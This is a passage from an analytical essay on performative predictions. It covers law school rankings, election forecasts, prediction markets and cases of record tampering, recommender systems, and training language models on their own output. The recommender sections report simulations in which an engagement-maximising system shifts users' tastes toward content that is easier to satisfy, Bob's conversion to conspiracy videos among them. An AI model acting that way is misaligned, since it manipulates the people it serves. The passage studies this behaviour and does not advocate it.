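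Russell Korobkin went further in 1998 and argued that the ranking's accuracy hardly matters. Its real use, he said, is to bring the best students and the best employers together. If both look to the schools at the top of the list, they will find each other there, however those schools were ranked. On this view, a self-fulfilling ranking is as harmless as the British convention of driving on the left. But unlike that convention, the ranking leads law schools to spend scholarship money and staff time on their places in the list. Stake and Alexeev also found no evidence that employers respond when a school's rank changes, so employers may rely on an older and more stable idea of which schools are good.

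The argument about disclosure is better, though the ranking was only partly responsible for the improvement. Applicants had learned from the ranking to ask for comparable numbers, but for years a school could count a graduate who was waiting tables as employed. The numbers became informative only when the ABA, which regulates law schools, began in 2012 to publish full-time legal jobs separately from other work and from jobs the schools themselves funded. It did so after pressure from graduates and a campaign group called Law School Transparency.

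### The boycott of 2022

In November 2022 Yale, which had come first in every ranking since 1990, announced it would no longer take part. Its dean, Heather Gerken, called the ranking "profoundly flawed" and said its emphasis on grades and test scores pushed schools to overlook promising students who couldn't afford test preparation. The New Republic's *Yale Law School's Revolt of the Elites* recounts that Harvard, Berkeley, Stanford, Georgetown and Columbia soon followed. About a dozen schools had joined by the end of the month.

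The schools that left could withhold only some of their data, and U.S. News went on ranking them. Simkovic (2022), in *Who are law school rankings meant to help?*, inferred from the deans' statements that they hoped to make the magazine change its formula, which it did. According to Reason's *The US News T14 Is Dead* (2026), from 2023 the magazine relied more on objective measures and moved away from spending per student, which schools could easily manipulate. By 2026, graduates' employment and their results on the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, made up 58% of the score. According to News Anyway's *US News Law School Rankings 2026 Just Made History* (2026), the reputation surveys made up 25%, down from 40%, so earlier rankings have less influence on new ones through the surveys.

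The new formula changed schools' ranks sharply. Texas A&M rose from 46th to 29th in 2023, far more than a year's improvement in teaching could explain. The New Republic had suspected that meeting Yale's objections would raise the leading schools even higher, but several of them fell. In the 2026 ranking, Stanford stood alone in first place, Yale tied for second with Chicago, and Harvard came sixth. Realtid's *Yale petas från förstaplatsen* reports that Berkeley dropped to 16th and that its dean blamed changes in the formula rather than any decline in the school.

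A few graduates can decide a school's place in the rankings. Lat reports that 98.4% of Stanford's 199 graduates from 2024 were in full-time, long-term jobs or further study, compared with 96.2% of Yale's 215. About three Stanford graduates and eight Yale graduates were not. Stanford also gained because U.S. News gives more credit for passing the bar in states where more candidates fail, such as California, where most Stanford graduates take the exam.

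The boycott improved the rankings more clearly than it returned the schools to their stated aims. Jobs and bar results are closer to what students pay for than library books or the opinions of distant deans, and a school now gains less by using scholarships to attract students with high test scores. But it can still raise its bar results by turning away applicants who might struggle, who may be the students Gerken wanted schools to stop overlooking. To show that the schools had returned to their aims, we would need evidence that they had moved scholarships back towards need, or admitted more of those students, and had done so more than schools that didn't boycott. Access does not appear to have widened nationally. Alonso (2026) reports in *Latest Law School Data Shows Lowest Acceptance Rate Since 2006* that only 65% of applicants received an offer in 2024–25, the lowest share since 2006,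 and that the share was lower for every racial group except white applicants. These figures provide little evidence about the boycott's effect, because applications had risen and the Supreme Court had ended race-conscious admissions in 2023.

Yale had also shown that it could act on its aims without leaving the rankings. In February 2022, nine months before the boycott, it announced free tuition for its poorest students. Yale was rich enough to afford this and, at the top of the list, risked much less than a school ranked 60th with little money and a rival just below it would have.

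### Open disagreement

Every year from 1997, the Law School Admission Council sent people registering for the LSAT a letter criticising the rankings. By 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited law schools had signed it. The deans kept competing for rank even though they had criticised the rankings in print and knew almost exactly how many colleagues agreed with them. This doesn't fit Kuran's model of preference falsification, in which people keep a disliked system going because they don't know how many others dislike it.

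The effect of a measure is easier to separate from the effect of fear in the case of law schools than in the Chinese famine or Soviet planning. In those two cases, officials who put a quota ahead of its purpose might have stopped if they could have spoken safely. Law school deans could speak safely, and the facts about the formula were public. But if one dean alone stopped competing, her school would lose students and donations to schools that continued, no matter how many of their deans agreed with her. The ABA's rules on reporting jobs avoided this problem because they applied to every accredited school at once.

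## Election forecasts and prediction markets

An election forecast reaches the voters whose choices it predicts, and most of them vote on a single day, whereas a law school ranking takes a year or more to reflect the choices of applicants who act on it. Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that a pollster could in principle allow for voters' reactions to a forecast and still be right. He was thinking of voters who might join the predicted winner, which political scientists call the bandwagon effect, or rally to the underdog. Voters may also stay at home because the result looks settled.

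Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had already shown who was winning. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports an estimate by Rebecca Morton and colleagues that this lowered turnout there by 12 percentage points. Morton and colleagues also found that the people who still voted were more likely to choose the winner. But exit polls report votes already cast. A forecast published weeks earlier leaves more doubt about the result, so its effect should be smaller.

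### Win probabilities and turnout

In a standard theory of voting, a person votes if P × B + D is greater than C. P is her estimate of the chance that her vote will decide the election, B is what she gains if her side wins, D is her sense of duty, and C is the time and trouble of voting. A forecast can lower P by making the race look one-sided.

How one-sided a race looks depends on whether the forecast gives vote shares or the probability of winning. Suppose polls put a candidate at 52% of the vote, with a typical error of two percentage points. Journalists used to call that a statistical tie, but if the errors follow a bell curve, she has an 84% chance of winning, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020).

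Westwood and colleagues described an invented Senate race to 4,151 Americans and randomly assigned them to see a candidate's expected share of the vote, her chance of winning, or both. An expected share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who read "55%" expected her to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who read "87%" expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. About 9% of the people who saw only her chance of winning gave nearly the same number for her vote share, so they had probably confused the two.

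The second experiment was a five-round game with 1,171 players. In each round, players joined a team at random, saw an invented forecast, and decided whether to pay $1 to vote for their team. Players on the winning team gained $2, and players on the losing team lost $2. When the forecast gave one team a 70% chance, players voted 3.4 percentage points less often than when it gave even odds. At 90%, they voted 6.9 points less often, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 10.2. The expected vote share had no detectable effect.

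Winning a round instead of losing it was worth $4 to a player, and voting cost $1, so voting was worth the money only if the vote had more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the round. More players voted than would have if everyone had followed that rule, so they seem to have judged roughly whether their vote might matter rather than calculated the odds precisely.

### Whether real voters stay at home

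The election forecaster Nate Silver said that none of this evidence supported the paper's claims, because the people in the first experiment were underconfident. He is right about their estimates of the candidate's chance of winning, since people who read that it was 87% put it at only 70% on average. But they also greatly overestimated her margin, so they thought the race was both less certain and less close than the forecast implied. Neither estimate shows whether they would have voted, and about 93% of participants said they would, whichever forecast they saw.

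Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that people misread win probabilities, but their four studies, with 854 participants, found no significant effect on intentions to vote. Gelman thinks their estimate is too noisy to settle the question. Urminsky has a better argument: the effect is smallest in close races, where it would matter most, because a win probability hardly changes what people believe about them. A great many people would have to stay at home to change the result of a lopsided race.

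Forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. She lost, with margins of 0.2 percentage points in Michigan, 0.7 in Pennsylvania and 0.8 in Wisconsin. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have contributed to her defeat.

That can be true only if the forecasts kept more of her supporters at home than of Donald Trump's. Suppose that in a state of 100,000 people, 51,000 prefer the favourite and 49,000 her opponent, and 60% of each group normally vote. If a 90% forecast lowers turnout by 6.9 points in both groups, the favourite still wins. She loses if turnout falls by about 2.4 points more among her supporters than among her opponent's. In the game, the two teams reacted alike, so a gap of that size would have to come from differences in who saw the forecasts. The websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences,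 and over 30% of Democrats expected one candidate to win comfortably. But nobody has measured how many of those Democrats stayed at home because they expected a comfortable win.

Field experiments give little support to the idea that people are more likely to vote when they expect a close race. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, asked voters before the 2010 elections for state governor how close they thought the race was, showed different voters different polls, and asked again. The voters changed their beliefs, but those who came to expect a closer race were no more likely to vote. However, the polls showed vote shares, which made no detectable difference in the game either. No comparable field experiment has tested win probabilities.

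In 2024 the main forecasts were close to even, so people had much less reason to think the race was over. If real voters behaved like the players in the game, a forecast of 58% would have lowered turnout by less than 1.5 points.

### How a prediction market works

That 58% came from Polymarket, which is one of the two largest prediction markets, along with Kalshi. People on these sites buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on Trump's victory costs 58 cents, a trader who thinks Trump has a 70% chance of winning expects to make 12 cents on average by buying it. Her purchase pushes the price up a little, so the price serves as a rough forecast, weighted by how much money people will risk on their opinions.

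Someone has to settle, or resolve, each contract by deciding whether the event happened. Elections are usually easy to settle because officials publish the result. For other events, the rules name a source, such as a particular map, weather station or news report. A trader who buys a contract on whether an army will capture a town is therefore betting on what the named map will show.

The number of such questions has grown quickly. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found markets on 460 of the 470 congressional seats up for election in 2026. In 2024, Polymarket covered 16% of races and Kalshi 9%. The share of these markets that were about who would win fell from 92% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Other markets were about turnout, endorsements or whether somebody would announce a candidacy, and one person can decide the outcome of some of those.

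### A map, a thermometer and a news report

Polymarket users bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of November 2025. Polymarket settled such bets with a map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington. Somebody at ISW changed the map to show Russian troops at a key intersection. Polymarket paid out, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that some gamblers stood to make a profit of 33,000%.

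Under the rules, a brief error on the map was enough to settle the market. In a similar market that closed six days later, according to Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21*, the intersection counted as captured if any part of it was red on the ISW map by the deadline, regardless of what happened afterwards.

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) confirmed in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) that someone had made an unauthorised edit to its map on the night of 15–16 November. It apologised but didn't mention betting. It soon removed one researcher's name from its website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that he had been fired. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dates the edit to the morning of 15 November, earlier than ISW does. The false edit and the payout are well established,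 but nobody has publicly shown that the person who made the edit had bet on the town or taken money from someone who had.

A bet on the weather can give someone a reason to heat a thermometer, even though weather is the standard example of something a forecast can't change. On 6 April 2026, after an afternoon averaging 18°C, the sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris suddenly recorded 22°C, and it did so again on 15 April. KEYT reports that one Polymarket user won $14,000 on the first reading and another won $20,000 on the second. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on both days was more than double the usual volume.

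An association of weather enthusiasts noticed the odd readings and alerted Météo-France, the national forecasting service. Météo-France had its technicians inspect the station, then filed a complaint of tampering with the police. Some enthusiasts suspected a battery-powered hairdryer, but investigators have not confirmed a cause.

The best-documented case of pressure on a reporter is that of Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel. On 10 March 2026 he reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the rules intercepted missiles didn't count. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how strangers began asking him to write that only fragments had fallen. One of them circulated a forged email in which he appeared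 to agree. Another bettor offered a fellow journalist a share of his winnings to persuade Fabian to change the report. Then a man who blamed Fabian for a $900,000 loss threatened his life and described where his family lived.

Fabian told The Washington Post that he had briefly considered changing the report (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He left it as it was and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities. The bettors failed only because Fabian, though frightened, refused to give in. If he had changed his article, readers who had never heard of Polymarket would have read a false report about the war.

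None of these people could move the Russian army, raise the temperature in Paris or stop the missile, so they tried to change the records instead. Captain Deployment's patrols also changed a record, but she didn't know it. Someone who alters a record to win a bet knows the truth, so an investigator may still be able to uncover it. A market could make the fraud harder by requiring two sources to agree or by waiting before it settles. ISW now labels its map to show whether staff are still editing it or the day's version is final. A market that settled only on final versions would have ignored the Myrnohrad edit.

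### Trading by insiders

Some bettors can profit without altering a record because they know something other traders don't. In April 2026 American prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who had helped plan the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. He allegedly bet over $33,000 on Polymarket in the days before the raid and won nearly $410,000, according to CoinGeek's *Prediction markets under fire as insiders game the system* (2026). He pleaded not guilty. Israeli prosecutors had already indicted a reservist and a civilian for allegedly using classified information to bet before the war with Iran in June 2025.

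In *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (2026), Levin, Deegan and colleagues distinguish trading on confidential information from trading on an event the trader can influence. The first kind can make a price more accurate. If Van Dyke did what prosecutors allege, his bets moved the price towards the truth. They could also have made the forecast self-defeating, because a Venezuelan official who noticed a sudden rise in the odds of an American raid might have moved the president somewhere safer.

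The second kind of trading gives traders a reason to bring about the outcome they bet on. In April 2026 Kalshi fined three candidates between about $540 and $6,230 each for betting on their own races, and suspended them for five years. According to Mondaq's *CFTC And Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* (2026), one of them had traded in a market on who would run for office that year, an outcome he could partly decide himself. Two had bet less than $100, and none was accused of changing his campaign to win a bet.

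Polymarket presented Van Dyke's arrest as proof that it can catch insiders, and Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, likewise argues that open trading records expose them (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Popular Information's *Polymarket celebrates insider trading scandal* (2026) replies that the indictment credits press and social media reports. The article adds that Van Dyke was easy to spot because he opened a new account and bet almost only on Venezuela, whereas a more careful insider could have spread small bets over several old accounts.

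American law also allows some trading on secret information. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees these markets, can act against traders who use such information deceptively and in breach of a duty to its source, but not against someone merely for knowing more than other traders. A friend who hears that a celebrity is about to announce a pregnancy usually has no such duty. In November 2026 the CFTC adopted permanent rules on how exchanges report trades, and in December it adopted a rule asserting its power to approve certain disputed contracts. Better trading data will help investigators find out who profited from a false map or thermometer reading, but won't make maps or readings harder to falsify.

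### Accuracy and correcting money

Defenders of prediction markets point first to their record. In 2024 Polymarket's traders favoured Trump when most poll-based forecasts showed a near tie, and *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) concludes that the traders beat the polls, especially in the swing states. One election is weak evidence. Trump's victory was only 1.16 times as likely under a forecast of 58% as under a forecast of 50%. The swing states add less evidence than they seem to, because polling errors tend to go the same way in all of them.

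*Prediction Markets?* examined more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Prices pointed to the right outcome in 93% of the markets on PredictIt (a smaller exchange), 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The exchanges offered different questions, so these percentages don't rank them fairly. The same contract also sold at different prices on different exchanges, which shouldn't last if traders quickly correct mistakes.

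Traders in a prediction market do not need to resemble the voters to predict who will win. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) models each vote as depending on the voter's own leanings and on a national mood that affects everyone. In this model, unrepresentative traders only need to judge whether the mood has passed the point where the vote would be tied.

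The second defence is that manipulation gives other traders a financial reason to correct the price. If a rich partisan pushes a candidate's price from 50 to 60 cents to make her look like the likely winner, other traders can profit by selling to him. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf, who studied American election betting back to the nineteenth century, found many newspaper complaints that partisans were pushing the odds to start a bandwagon, but little sign that the effect on prices lasted.

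Large bets can also be sincere. Fortune (2024) reported that about 1% of Polymarket's users drove up Trump's price in October 2024. Much of the money came from one French trader who bet around $30 million, and many people suspected he was trying to make Trump appear to have momentum. He later said he had commissioned private polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote. Trump won the election, so the trader's bets had moved the price in the right direction.

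Prices can be slow to recover from manipulation in markets with few traders. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers placed random bets in 817 small markets on a play-money site. The effects on prices faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, or with an outside source of probabilities such as a published forecast, were harder to manipulate. Prices would probably recover faster with real money at stake. But many of the new markets on individual congressional races are small, so the results may apply better to them than to the presidential market.

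Traders who correct mispriced contracts also can't fix a false record. Their bets move the price towards what the contract will pay, which depends on the source it names. In the Myrnohrad market, a trader who knew that Ukraine still held the intersection and bet on it lost money, while one who knew about the false edit in advance would have made a large profit. A market that pays out according to the map can get an excellent accuracy score even when the map is wrong.

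### When everyone watches the same number

People can also rely too much on a forecast that nobody has manipulated. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. PredictIt's odds of the Republicans keeping the House then rose above 50%, and the interest rate on American government bonds rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Westwood and colleagues think traders were following the website. FiveThirtyEight soon changed its method, and the Republicans lost the House.

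The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published a model of this problem in 2002. Each person estimates a quantity, such as the value of a bond, and wants the estimate to be accurate. She also wants it to be close to everyone else's, because a trader does better if others value the bond as she does. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also sees a private one. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let a be the precision of the public signal, b the precision of the private one, and r the strength of the wish to match others, from 0 to 1.

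Somebody who cared only about being right would weight the two signals in proportion to a and b. In the model, people weight them in proportion to a and b(1 − r). They lean towards the public signal because it also helps them predict what others will say. If the signals are equally precise and r is 0.5, the public signal gets two-thirds of the weight instead of half.

This is harmful because an error in the public signal pushes everyone in the same direction, while private errors mostly cancel out across a crowd. The table shows the result when r = 0.75 and b = 1.

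| Precision of public signal | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

People's estimates get worse as the precision of the public signal rises from zero to 1/8, and better after that. In general, a small improvement in public information does harm only if a/b is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r). This can't happen when r is 0.5 or less, because that product is then zero or negative.

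Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model supports openness. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 0.75. Making public information more precise can therefore do harm only if that information is at most one-eighth as precise as what each person knows privately. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which employs many economists. It is just as unlikely for national elections, where an average of many polls is far more precise than one voter's impression of her neighbours.

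Morris, Shin and Hui Tong answered that Svensson had considered only small improvements. Someone deciding whether to publish a forecast at all should compare publishing it with having no forecast. By that comparison, publishing does harm whenever a/b is less than 2r − 1, a much wider range. In the table, every public signal with a precision below 1/2 is worse than no signal. A weak forecast of a little-known local race could fall into that range if its readers cared a lot about agreeing with each other.

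The model also assumes that matching others has no benefit for society as a whole, because one trader's gain from guessing the crowd's opinion is another's loss. This assumption fits financial speculation, but not people who need to agree on a plan, such as voters trying to unite behind one opposition candidate. A shared forecast could help them even if it were less accurate than their private guesses.

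### An accurate forecast of failure

Suppose ten villagers could build a flood barrier if at least six of them helped. Each will help only if she thinks her help will decide whether it gets built. A forecaster tells each of them how many of the others will help. If he says six or more, each villager thinks she isn't needed, so nobody helps. If he says four or fewer, each thinks the project is hopeless, and again nobody helps. If he says five, each thinks she is the sixth helper they need, so all ten help and the barrier gets built. But the forecast was wrong, because each villager was joined by nine others instead of five. The only forecast that comes true is that nobody will help, and then the barrier doesn't get built.

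In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis and colleagues (2024) studied a richer version of this dilemma. Their simulated agents face a shared risk and use the accuracy of earlier forecasts to decide whether to trust a new forecast of what the group will do. Searching for predictions that were both stable and accurate was very likely to end with the lowest possible welfare for the group.

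A forecaster who cared about the village might want to keep saying "five", but the villagers would notice that he had been wrong and might ignore him the next time. Góis and colleagues show that a forecaster who knows how people respond to his forecasts can find better compromises between accuracy and welfare. Their method assumes a correct model of those responses, which real forecasters seldom have. Someone would also have to decide how much accuracy to give up, and if the public found out, it might reasonably stop treating the numbers as forecasts.

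## Recommendation systems and language models

An election forecast gives everyone the same number, but a video app makes a separate forecast for each user whenever she opens it and shows her only the resulting list of videos. If the app predicts that she will like a video, it puts the video near the top, where she is more likely to click on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give this as an example of a self-fulfilling prediction. Chatbots also learn from the people they influence, though more slowly, because companies train new versions on text and ratings from people who have used the old ones.

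### From clicks to tastes

Suppose an app shows a viewer ten videos every evening, six about cooking and four about politics. She likes both subjects equally and watches half of each, so she watches three cooking videos and two political ones. If the app divides the next evening's list in proportion to what she watched, the split stays at 60/40. The two police districts with equal crime had the same problem. The app can correct it by dividing the number of videos she watched on each subject by the number it showed her, which gives 50% for both.

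Now suppose that people come to like what they see often. After some months she watches 60% of the cooking videos and 40% of the political ones. The corrected figures now show, accurately, that she prefers cooking, but they don't show that she might have preferred politics if the app had started with a different split. The app is no longer wrong about what she wants, as it was in the first case, but it has changed what she wants.

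There is some experimental evidence that a prediction can change how much people like something. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) showed people a made-up rating for a television programme and told them a recommendation system had predicted they would give it that rating. People who saw a high rating rated the programme higher after watching it than people who saw a low one. This is a change in one reported rating, however, and a lasting change of taste would be harder to show.

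### How far a search engine can move clicks

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a way to measure how much influence a platform has over its users. The measure uses a chosen outcome, such as minutes watched per day, and the set of changes the platform could make to its algorithm. For each change, it takes the distance that each user's outcome would move and averages this over all users. The platform's performative power is the largest of these averages. If the most disruptive change would move three users' outcomes by 10, 0 and 20 minutes, the platform's performative power over them is 10 minutes.

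The best a firm with little performative power can do is fit its predictions to users as they are, but a firm with a lot of this power can also gain by steering them. In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most performative power, that competitors reduce it, and that the ability to treat each user differently increases it.

The idea can be used in competition law. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison services down its search results while giving its own a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. How much this hurt the rivals depends on how many clicks a website loses when it moves down the page.

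Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this without Google's help. Their paper borrows its title from MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera*. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. Each time one of them searched, the extension randomly left the page alone or rearranged it, for example by swapping the first two results. This took about 40 milliseconds, and feedback from a trial run gave no sign that people noticed.

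Over five months the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google. The top result got 43% of the clicks in its usual place and 24% when it was one place lower, a loss of about 44%. It lost more than half when it was two places lower. On searches where Google would show a shopping box, adding adverts and boxes and moving the top result down one place together reduced its clicks by 66%. The researchers had approached the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. But the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain.

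Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Clicks alone could therefore appear to support several different rankings, each close to performatively stable. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there, so Google's order wasn't arbitrary. The researchers could separate the effect of position from the effect of the result itself because they had assigned the positions at random.

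The experiment is relevant to how societies lose track of reality, because clicks are not an independent check on which result is most useful. Nobody measured whether the new order changed what people wanted, so the experiment provides no evidence about how societies lose track of their goals.

### Changing people to fit the recommendations

A recommendation system designed to keep users interested for months can improve its score by finding out what they like. It can also improve its score by shifting their tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because there is more material for them.

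In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to show how this could happen. They created artificial users whose tastes responded to what they saw, and trained a recommender by trial and error to maximise engagement over a long period. Its recommendations scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes users ended up with, but −0.08 when judged by the tastes they started with. A recommender that considered only the next click also shifted tastes, but less.

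Tastes change without recommenders too, so a person's starting tastes are not always the right standard. Carroll and colleagues also estimated how tastes would have developed if users had seen random recommendations, and penalised a recommender for shifting tastes away from that course. The penalised recommender could still engage users. These results depend on how the artificial users were built. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how much real systems shift preferences in harmful ways.

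Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide which preferences count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a man called Bob. At first Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Suppose that a day of such videos is worth −100 to the original Bob and +100 to the converted one, and that a day without them is worth 0 to both. Over ten days the totals are:

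| Whose preferences count | Never show the videos | Show them every day |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob's | 0 | −1,000 |
| The converted Bob's | 0 | +1,000 |
| Bob's on each day, as they are then | 0 | +800 |

The last row most closely matches recommenders that learn from clicks as users make them. Converting him loses 100 points on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other nine, so it is the best policy.

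Using the preferences Bob had at the start instead could also serve him badly. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he opens his account, the system would have to keep showing him conspiracy videos, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Likewise, a therapy chatbot that served a patient's initial preferences might keep encouraging the unhealthy thoughts he arrived with.

The numbers also don't show whether the influence is bad. If the videos were piano practice, which Bob dreads for a day and then loves, the numbers would be the same, but many people would want the system to influence him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what a system should do for people whose preferences change. Each either allows influence that people could reasonably object to or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations.

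The instruction "give people what they want" is therefore incomplete if the system can change what they want. This problem concerns goals, and it remains even if everyone has the facts right. It resembles Nguyen's value capture, except that here the system's score rises when the user changes. Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable compromises are possible, since people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends who change their minds.

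### What happened when researchers changed the feeds

Experiments on real feeds have given mixed results. Around the 2020 American election, Meta let outside researchers alter what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two of these experiments. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, but this didn't make people's attitudes less polarised. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts and found no effect on polarisation either, though people who no longer saw those posts knew less about the news.

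An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did change some political attitudes. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that 4,965 people took part. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no change in which party people identified with.

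Switching the algorithm off had little effect. While it was on, it had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds. This may explain some of Meta's null results. Most people in those experiments had used the algorithmic feed for years, so if it had already shaped their views, the experiments would not have detected it.

The result concerns goals more than facts, since it is about what people want the government to deal with first. It also shows why a platform can't treat the accounts someone follows as an independent record of her interests, because the algorithm influenced which accounts she followed. However, the result comes from one platform in one summer, and Nature Asia reports that X's algorithm at the time favoured conservative and activist posts over traditional news outlets. A different algorithm might influence people in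 the opposite direction or hardly at all.

Researchers have since tried to reduce polarisation by reordering feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), 9,386 users had either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives during the 2024 American campaign. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance. Polarisation fell, and there were also significant effects on how positive people's experiences were and how long they spent on the platforms, but not on political knowledge, mental health or support for partisan violence. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a related experiment in which people became more polarised when posts hostile to democracy or to the other party were ranked higher, and less polarised when those posts were ranked lower. In the paper's own controlled experiments,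 combining rewards for engagement with personalised rankings led people to more extreme material.

These studies show that ranking can change political attitudes, but usually only slightly. They can't measure the effect of a ranking that everyone uses, because when researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, the participants' friends and the people who write the posts carry on as before. Changing everyone's feed could also change what people write, which might make the effect larger or smaller.

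### Training on the text of earlier models

A language model is a program trained on a vast collection of text to predict the next word. When people publish text that a model wrote, later models may be trained on it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recent American news articles.

A normal distribution is enough to show the simplest version of the problem. Suppose someone takes 100 measurements from one, such as people's heights, and fits a normal curve to them. They then draw 100 new values from the fitted curve, fit another curve to only those values, and repeat. The usual estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because the sample's values are closer to their own mean than to the true mean.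 With 100 values, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round, so after 100 rounds it is about 37% of the original (0.99^100).

A typical run does worse than the average, because a few lucky runs raise it. About half of all runs would end with less than 13% of the original variance, with very tall and very short people disappearing first. The centre of the curve also wanders, so the last curve is too narrow and in the wrong place.

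Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found a similar decline in a small language model. They trained each version of the model on text generated by the previous version. By the ninth version, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The paper made this decline, known as "model collapse", a popular worry.

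Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the decline depends on throwing the old data away. If each round of the bell-curve example adds its 100 new measurements to a pool and fits the next curve to the whole pool, the first round still loses 1% of the variance, but the second loses only a quarter of 1% and the third a ninth of 1%. The total loss never exceeds about 1.6%, however many rounds there are. They proved a similar limit for a simple statistical model and found no collapse in small language models whose training data kept the original text.

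Later findings are less clear-cut than those of either paper. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved that in some statistical models even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight meanings of "model collapse" in the research and argued that the most alarming predictions assume developers will do things they have no reason to do, such as deleting their real data. Developers also filter their training data and can check synthetic answers to mathematics or programming problems automatically. Outright collapse therefore now looks unlikely, but models could still gradually lose rare material, which would mean a loss of facts without a change in what people want.

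*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points out that these remedies protect the text but not the people who write it. A company can commission new essays from human authors and exclude every machine-written sentence from its collection, but if those authors have spent years talking to chatbots, their essays are still not independent of earlier models.

### The lock-in hypothesis

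In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) try to show what this second loop could do. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes her own observations and also consults the AI, which pools everyone's opinions and reports the result. She treats its answer as independent evidence, although it already includes her earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. The AI then pools her new, more confident opinion with the others.

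The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: how many people there are, how much the AI trusts each person, and how much each person trusts the AI. Trust of 0.1 means treating someone's opinion as though it rested on a tenth of the evidence they claim. If the product is below 1, everyone eventually finds the true value, but if it is above 1, they are certain to settle on a false one. With 100 people and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 4. The weight of old opinions then grows roughly fourfold each time they pass through the AI, while a new observation adds only a fixed amount, so early errors soon outweigh all later evidence.

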